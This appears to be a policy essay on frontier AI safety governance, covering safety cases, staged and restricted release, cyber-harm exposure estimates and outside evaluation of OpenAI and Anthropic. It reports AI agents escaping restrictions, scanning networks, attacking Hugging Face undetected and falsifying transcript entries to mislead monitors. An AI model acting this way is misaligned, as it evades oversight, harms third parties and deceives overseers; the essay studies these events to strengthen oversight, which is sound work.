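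Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds the power. He also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. The events of May support him, since agents got out through the shared service less than three weeks after the first known attempt failed. Mowshowitz thinks adopting the whole list would be a great improvement, but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

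OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them in September. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system, Control Room, can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This system is useful, but OpenAI lost weeks in June and July because nobody gave the instruction.

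### Anthropic's 30 days

Anthropic's comparable rule gives the company 30 days to analyse any model already in internal use that it judges could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Whether the rule covers a model therefore depends on a judgement that Anthropic makes before the full analysis.

OpenAI's review comes before staff start using a model, while Anthropic's analysis can come afterwards. Thirty days may be soon enough for a slow danger, such as a model that gradually biases the training of its successor. But OpenAI's agents took about five days to go from their first message on the main board to the end of the attack. For faster dangers, Anthropic would have to rely on other measures, such as its planned central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

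### Cost, delay and proof

These commitments require more computing and slow research and releases. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it monitors. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research environments, and says that the new requirements slow its releases. Some of the delayed research is presumably safety research, though OpenAI is moving that work to the secured environments first.

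OpenAI replies that its rivals should bear the same burden. In Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. That disadvantage doesn't excuse weaker precautions in the meantime, because OpenAI's test led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which had no say in the test. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and that the difficulty of doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if the developer could easily pay for it and did. By that standard the July attack might have been tolerable, but a developer would have to show beforehand that the next one couldn't be far worse.

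The objection that outsiders can't verify any of this is harder to answer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job and how often the alarm was false. OpenAI can reply that it let investigators in after the July attack. It can also point to agreements signed in November, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, under which outside assessors will examine training and internal use.

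The July investigation supports that reply only in part. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. METR did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident, and the earlier failures in training were outside its remit. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

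Even full access to the records may not show what an agent did. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the logs were intact but the commands in them were misleading. Tamper-proof storage would then preserve the false entries too, so a safety case would also need evidence of the agent's actions that the agent could not influence.

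## Staged and restricted release

A developer can keep a finished model inside the company or let others use it in one of three ways. Trusted access limits a capability to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A public interface, such as ChatGPT or a paid API, lets almost anyone send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model and run it. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, with a check between them.

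Publishing a model's weights is the only form of release that can't be reversed. While a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor its use, tighten the safeguards, close accounts or shut the model down. Once the weights are published, the developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards that their holders can't remove. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper on OpenAI's website, lists the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading among the main reasons advanced models are hard to regulate.

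### GPT-2 and structured access

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version in February, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI concluded that the delay had given it and outside researchers time to study misuse and the detection of machine-written text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

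The low level of misuse doesn't show whether the caution was necessary, because it could mean either that the model was harmless or that a dangerous model was handled well. The delay was also easy to get around. Two computer science graduates published their own replica of the full model in August, before OpenAI had released the original. OpenAI released progressively larger versions, but it published the weights each time, so it couldn't take any version back.

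In 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an interface and kept the weights. Toby Shevlane generalized this approach in a 2022 paper on structured access, arguing that people should be able to use a model without being able to obtain a copy and alter it. In 2023, Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, described six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. She argued that every level has drawbacks. Openness makes misuse harder to control, while closure concentrates power and leaves fewer outsiders able to examine the model.

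### What a developer gains by waiting

Limited use can reveal things that tests missed, and a developer that starts with strict safeguards can loosen them as it learns which requests are harmless. But people who have passed a background check don't represent attackers well, so the developer will learn much more from them about false alarms and useful applications than about how criminals would get around the safeguards.

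Waiting also gives defenders time to repair weaknesses. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so OpenAI argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) for equipping trusted defenders before attackers have similar tools at scale. One of its specialised models found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. Google fixed the Chrome problem after OpenAI reported it privately.

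Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that giving defenders a head start works, but only temporarily. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), said that each round of repairs with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each substantially better model.

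Finally, the developer can withdraw a hosted model. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that Anthropic did so in 2026 after an American export control order. Anthropic was responding to the order rather than to a discovery about the models, but it could not have complied if it had published the weights.

### How much exposure is too much?

Anterola and colleagues try to put a number on the difference between release options. They start from their earlier figure of $67.9 billion a year in added cyber harm from public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They then assume:

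harm under a release condition = exposure factor × harm under public access

The factor for a public interface is 1 by definition. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to bring the factor down to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 percent. The paper's own factors give these results:

| Release condition | Assumed exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
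| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Some factors are ranges because they depend on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues assume that identity checks keep out nearly all unskilled criminals but that state hackers can often pose as legitimate customers.

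All these factors are assumptions. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and want auditors to replace them with measurements, such as how often an identity check accepts an impostor. The conclusion about trusted access is sensitive to them. The calculation uses a factor of 0.9 percent for the criminal groups that attack large companies. If it were 5 percent, the figure for trusted access would also exceed $1 billion. The 1.5 percent target is uncertain too. It ranges from about 0.7 to 7 percent, depending on the estimate used for the total cost of cybercrime.

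The $1 billion limit, taken from California's SB 53, applies to the damage from a single incident. The calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes, so a total above $1 billion doesn't mean any one attack would meet the legal definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference.

An annual total also leaves out the main drawback of open weights, which is that the developer can't withdraw them. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after three months, the developer can end the exposure, whereas published weights keep adding to the harm for as long as people find them useful. A factor of 2 may be reasonable for the first year, but it doesn't account for the developer's inability to stop the harm later.

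The calculation is most useful for deciding what to require of trusted access. A developer that says it offers a model only to vetted users should be able to show what share of the dangerous use it has excluded.

### One Anthropic model, two levels of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model, in what it called a gated research preview, to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By then the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

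Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but said that general release would have to wait for safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, chief executive Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had planned a wider release for February but delayed it by four months to develop the safeguards.

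On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with some requests that looked like distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing, in collaboration with the American government.

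Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to catch more than they needed to, and said they acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. It sent doubtful requests to a model that couldn't do much harm with them, so it didn't have to rely entirely on precise safeguards. This is a sensible way to release the rest of a model's abilities early, and users still get an answer, but it disadvantages people whose ordinary work is in the filtered fields.

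After the export control order, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable and later restored it for a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a company product page that includes earlier notices.

Anthropic had loosened the filters by November, when it released version 5.2 of both models. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research. Organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme could also use Mythos through a product that scans their code for flaws, which gave them one function of the model without open-ended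 access. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for verified security teams in the American public sector.

The pairing spreads the benefits much further than Glasswing did, but it relies more heavily on the filters. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get into a vetted organisation's account, whereas anyone with an ordinary account can look for requests that Fable's filters don't recognise. In the exposure calculation, a filtered public interface causes more than 100 times as much harm as trusted access. Fable's filters may be far better than that calculation assumes, but a 55 percent fall in blocked requests doesn't establish this, because it could come from fewer false alarms, more missed attacks, or both.

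### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release after its cyber assessment in August 2026, and began the release on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days".

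A gap of a few days is too short for defenders to repair much, or for OpenAI to learn much from their use. Withholding Astra's strongest cyber functions from nearly everyone was a more important protection. OpenAI planned to open those functions to a small group of testers, then to a wider tier called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considered high-risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, so it can also catch harmful actions that no user asked for.

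OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking code, and Red covers penetration testing and building working attacks. Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Daybreak users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. OpenAI decides each application at its discretion, and its criteria include how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general.

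By late November, 11 weeks after the launch, OpenAI still offered Astra with reduced refusals only to Red customers, though it said it was working on extending this to Blue. It had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model exploited recent browser flaws to run arbitrary code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI tightened its default restrictions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the tighter restrictions block some legitimate research, and that the new model is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted cyber tasks.

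GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the rules, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent is nearly six times the 1.5 percent target, though the two figures measure different things. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which should lower the exposure, but attackers can try again, which raises it. Still, refusals alone seem unlikely to bring a public release close to the target.

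### Who gets access, and for how long it matters

Critics object that these arrangements let a company decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large American companies, while a small hospital or a foreign water utility may run equally vulnerable systems and have nobody to apply for access. Choosing firms that maintain widely used software is easier to defend, because everyone who installs their updates benefits. Those updates do little for an organisation whose weaknesses are in its own code or in machines it can't update.

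The company also chooses who may check its work. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that, for the first time, AISI was not among those testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 two months later. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such decisions less arbitrary, although a company could not realistically publish every reason for suspecting an applicant.

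Researchers outside large organisations have perhaps the strongest complaint. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's own figures from August cover a set of advanced requests, such as ones for chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of them under ordinary access and 2 percent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95 percent. In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

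These requests are also the ones an attacker would most want answered, so high refusal rates don't prove that OpenAI's restrictions are too strict. But an independent researcher who needs to show that a flaw is exploitable before a vendor will fix it can be fully honest and still be unable to get access.

Another objection is that restriction achieves little because others soon catch up. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could also complete AISI's simulated network attack. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, followed in July, about three months behind the first closed models. Its average progress, however, was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a lag of about five months.

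A lead of a few months is still worth having, but only if defenders use it. The case for restriction therefore depends heavily on how quickly vendors write fixes and customers install them, which an AI company mostly can't control. Distillation can also shorten the lead. Amodei says the commercial threat worries him less than the possibility that a copy could acquire the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

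### The case for open weights

The withdrawal of Mythos is a good argument for open weights. Defenders who had built their work around it lost access because of one government's order, and American organisations regained access first. Nobody could have taken away a model the defenders had downloaded. A bank or a ministry can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, without showing confidential code to a foreign company, and can keep using a version it has tested.

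Open weights also help safety research. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat each other's experiments without asking permission. They can attack a proposed safeguard in ways that an interface doesn't allow, such as further training, which defeated the attempts at "unlearning" described earlier. A developer could privately give some outsiders this access, but it would again be choosing its own examiners.

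For models well below the thresholds for severe risk, these benefits make a strong case for publication, and GPT-2 now looks like such a model. Above those thresholds, criminals could use the same freedom from the developer's control to cause severe harm. Supporters of openness can reply that the marginal risk is small once similar models are widely available. That supports publishing later, after defenders have worked with the closed version and other developers have caught up, but it doesn't justify publication by the first developer to reach a dangerous capability.

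Delaying the release of a model's weights by a few months makes more sense for cyberattacks than for biology. Software vendors can use the time to fix flaws, leaving fewer for the published model to find. Human vulnerability to a pathogen has no comparable fix. Vaccines, better surveillance and stricter checks on DNA orders would help, but they take much longer than a few months, so such a delay would achieve very little for a model with dangerous biological abilities.

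## Evaluation by outsiders

A developer that tests its own model earns more if the result is reassuring, and even an honest developer can miss its own mistakes. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers against known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessment can confirm the company's safety claims, catch blind spots and build public trust. But the public has reason to trust the result only if the outsider could have found problems and was free to report them.

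### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outsiders can test a model, review the developer's own risk assessment, or audit the developer's practices.

A test shows what a model can do, or how it behaves, under particular conditions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI provided the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. The results apply only to the versions tested, which matters if a company makes a last-minute change. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, but that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

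A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its models are safe enough. This may not require new tests, but the reviewer needs the unredacted argument, the data behind it, and answers to follow-up questions.

An auditor checks whether the company does what it says, for instance whether staff respond to alerts and whether monitoring covers every agent. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor who could read OpenAI's incident records might have questioned how it handled the June network scan.

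The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits of this kind to become normal. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Such levels would let readers distinguish a week of testing from a year of inspection, which they can't do when a company says only that outsiders evaluated its model.

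### Access, time and freedom to publish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model prompts and read its answers. With access to the weights and internal computations, they can retrain the model, attack it more effectively and look for the causes of its behaviour. They also need "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, the developer's own test results and similar information. For example, John Steidley of Palisade Research says that outsiders need training data and logs to find out whether a developer trained its model to do well on a test for shutdown resistance (reported in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

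Evaluators rarely get enough time. They often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade, quoted by NPR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra in five business days, reduced the scope of its work, and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

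Freedom to publish varies even for the same evaluator. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know about the restriction but can't tell what METR would have written without it.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues address the problems faced by researchers who have no agreement with a company. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to pass each report to every developer whose system may share the flaw. Such a scheme could draw on people a company would never have thought to invite, but they could examine only what the public can use.

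### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

After several company leaders endorsed embedded evaluators in September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access like that of its staff. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least these conditions:

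- Evaluators are independent. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may request redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
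- Evaluators are safe from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding, if they reach unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including one-to-one conversations with staff. The company can still protect data that belongs to its customers and other third parties.

These conditions would not give evaluators the power to stop a release or a training run. Evaluators could influence the company only through its board, its staff and the public, so the rules on publication matter a great deal. Some signatories also have a stake in the demand for evaluators. Jacob Steinhardt, for instance, runs Transluce, which now evaluates OpenAI. But a competent list would be hard to write without such people, and the conditions would make it harder for them to fake their own work.

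The signatories give AEF-1 as an example of how to standardise such terms. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it. An evaluator answers a list of questions about its working conditions and conflicts of interest, then publishes the answers. As SecureBio's case shows, readers then know to give a rushed evaluation less weight, but the evaluator still doesn't get more time.

### When Anthropic must let others check

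Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It says it is working towards regular public reviews of these reports by outsiders. It must arrange one only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors) can decide that the public version omits that much.

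A model that could help design a new pathogen therefore doesn't make a review compulsory, even if Anthropic heavily redacts the report. Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold, so it can postpone a compulsory review by concluding that none has. According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), the Trust gained the power to request a review in other cases in April 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report.

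The rules on who may review are stricter. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and should know how such tests can mislead. Their organisation can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. Neither the organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The Trust has to approve the choice.

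Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. It may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers say whether the evidence and reasoning are good enough, whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and whether any redactions bear on a disagreement. They must keep confidential details secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

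As written, these terms are much better than the ones METR had for testing GPT-5.6 Sol. But the formal review begins after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, and they don't have to change anything if the reviewer disagrees. Anthropic says it would like to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, and that it may require this later.

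Anthropic also promises to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it has followed its own procedures. The review doesn't cover whether those procedures kept the risk low.

### What METR disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, though the clause has not required Anthropic to commission any of the reviews. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the original version and a revision it received on 3 March, and published both reviews.

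METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February report had argued, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

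METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. In an updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written after Anthropic had planned some changes, METR repeated that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

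This review found a miscounted survey answer, which no test of Opus 4.6 could have revealed. But METR published it late, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and a month after Anthropic announced the far more capable Mythos Preview.

The most important disagreement so far concerns the speed of AI research. In its August report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold at which automation doubles progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim and gave it 11 weeks. METR interviewed researchers and saw test scores for three internal models that were more capable than any available to the public.

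The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

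Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought this meant Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's range includes values well below a doubling, so Anthropic could still argue that it hasn't. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, its next heavily redacted report on such a model will require an outside review. The reviewer would have 30 days to do the sort of work that took METR 11 weeks.

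Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80 percent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too.

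His second reason is serious, since an explanation of what makes AI research faster would probably also help people who don't care about safety. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing any of it, which is a good argument for the Forum's condition that companies use several evaluators.

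### Four companies at once

A review of one company can't show whether its problems are unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work.

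METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow within months.

Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This lets METR draw frank conclusions, but a company can still keep the most embarrassing evidence from the public.

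About two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this wasn't quite the danger METR had described, but the agents did coordinate for days without the company noticing. METR's general warning was sound, but METR had no power to make OpenAI act on it.

### Employee-like access

On 12 September, in an essay on slowing AI progress, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

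Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators will have such access, according to NPR. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote AI tools to businesses, and neither company mentioned the possible conflict of interest in its press release. The arrangement seems to meet the Forum's condition on access but not its condition on independence, which rules out other significant business with the developer. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any findings or further partners since. McCandlish says METR's 11-week review was separate from the pledge.

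OpenAI had already tried a short outside evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents, and they found several. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked with an escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

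On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, records of training runs that include the models' reasoning, and access to intermediate versions of the models.

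OpenAI limits this access to agreed models, periods and claims. It can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. Apollo can interview only authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest others. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact anything simply because it is unfavourable.

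Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also limit when Apollo can publish what it is told. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an alarm, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, even if it can't publish the claim itself.

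METR will choose its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including problems the company's monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors. Transluce will check whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the test results to decide on releases. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

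| The Forum's condition | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|
| Independence | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, and METR sets its own priorities within one run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several viewpoints | Four organisations with different expertise, each with its own task |
| Transparency | Apollo can publish its terms, methods and conclusions. OpenAI can redact evidence and block claims that rest only on interviews |
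| No retaliation | OpenAI can't suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it decides whom to invite back |
| Access like senior staff | OpenAI limits which models, periods and employees Apollo can examine, and nobody gets the internal Slack |

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the condition that there be several viewpoints, although its four evaluators have separate tasks and so will have few chances to contradict each other. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

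The biggest shortfall is in access, which Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks OpenAI is quietly going back on Altman's promise. OpenAI has since fired him, so he may hold a grudge, but few people know more about what such evaluators need.

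OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed. It says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

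The reply is partly persuasive. Six people working for four months is a large improvement on the six days that outsiders spent investigating the Hugging Face attack, and an evaluator with a specific claim to check may make more progress than one who is free to look at anything. The lack of formal standards is a weaker excuse, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

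Many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This seems doubtful if they had worked under the November terms. The best warnings were the forbidden internet access in May and the network scan in June. Someone limited to selected models and approved interviews might never have heard about either, while someone with ordinary access to staff and their messages would have been much more likely to.

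### Can outsiders do the job?

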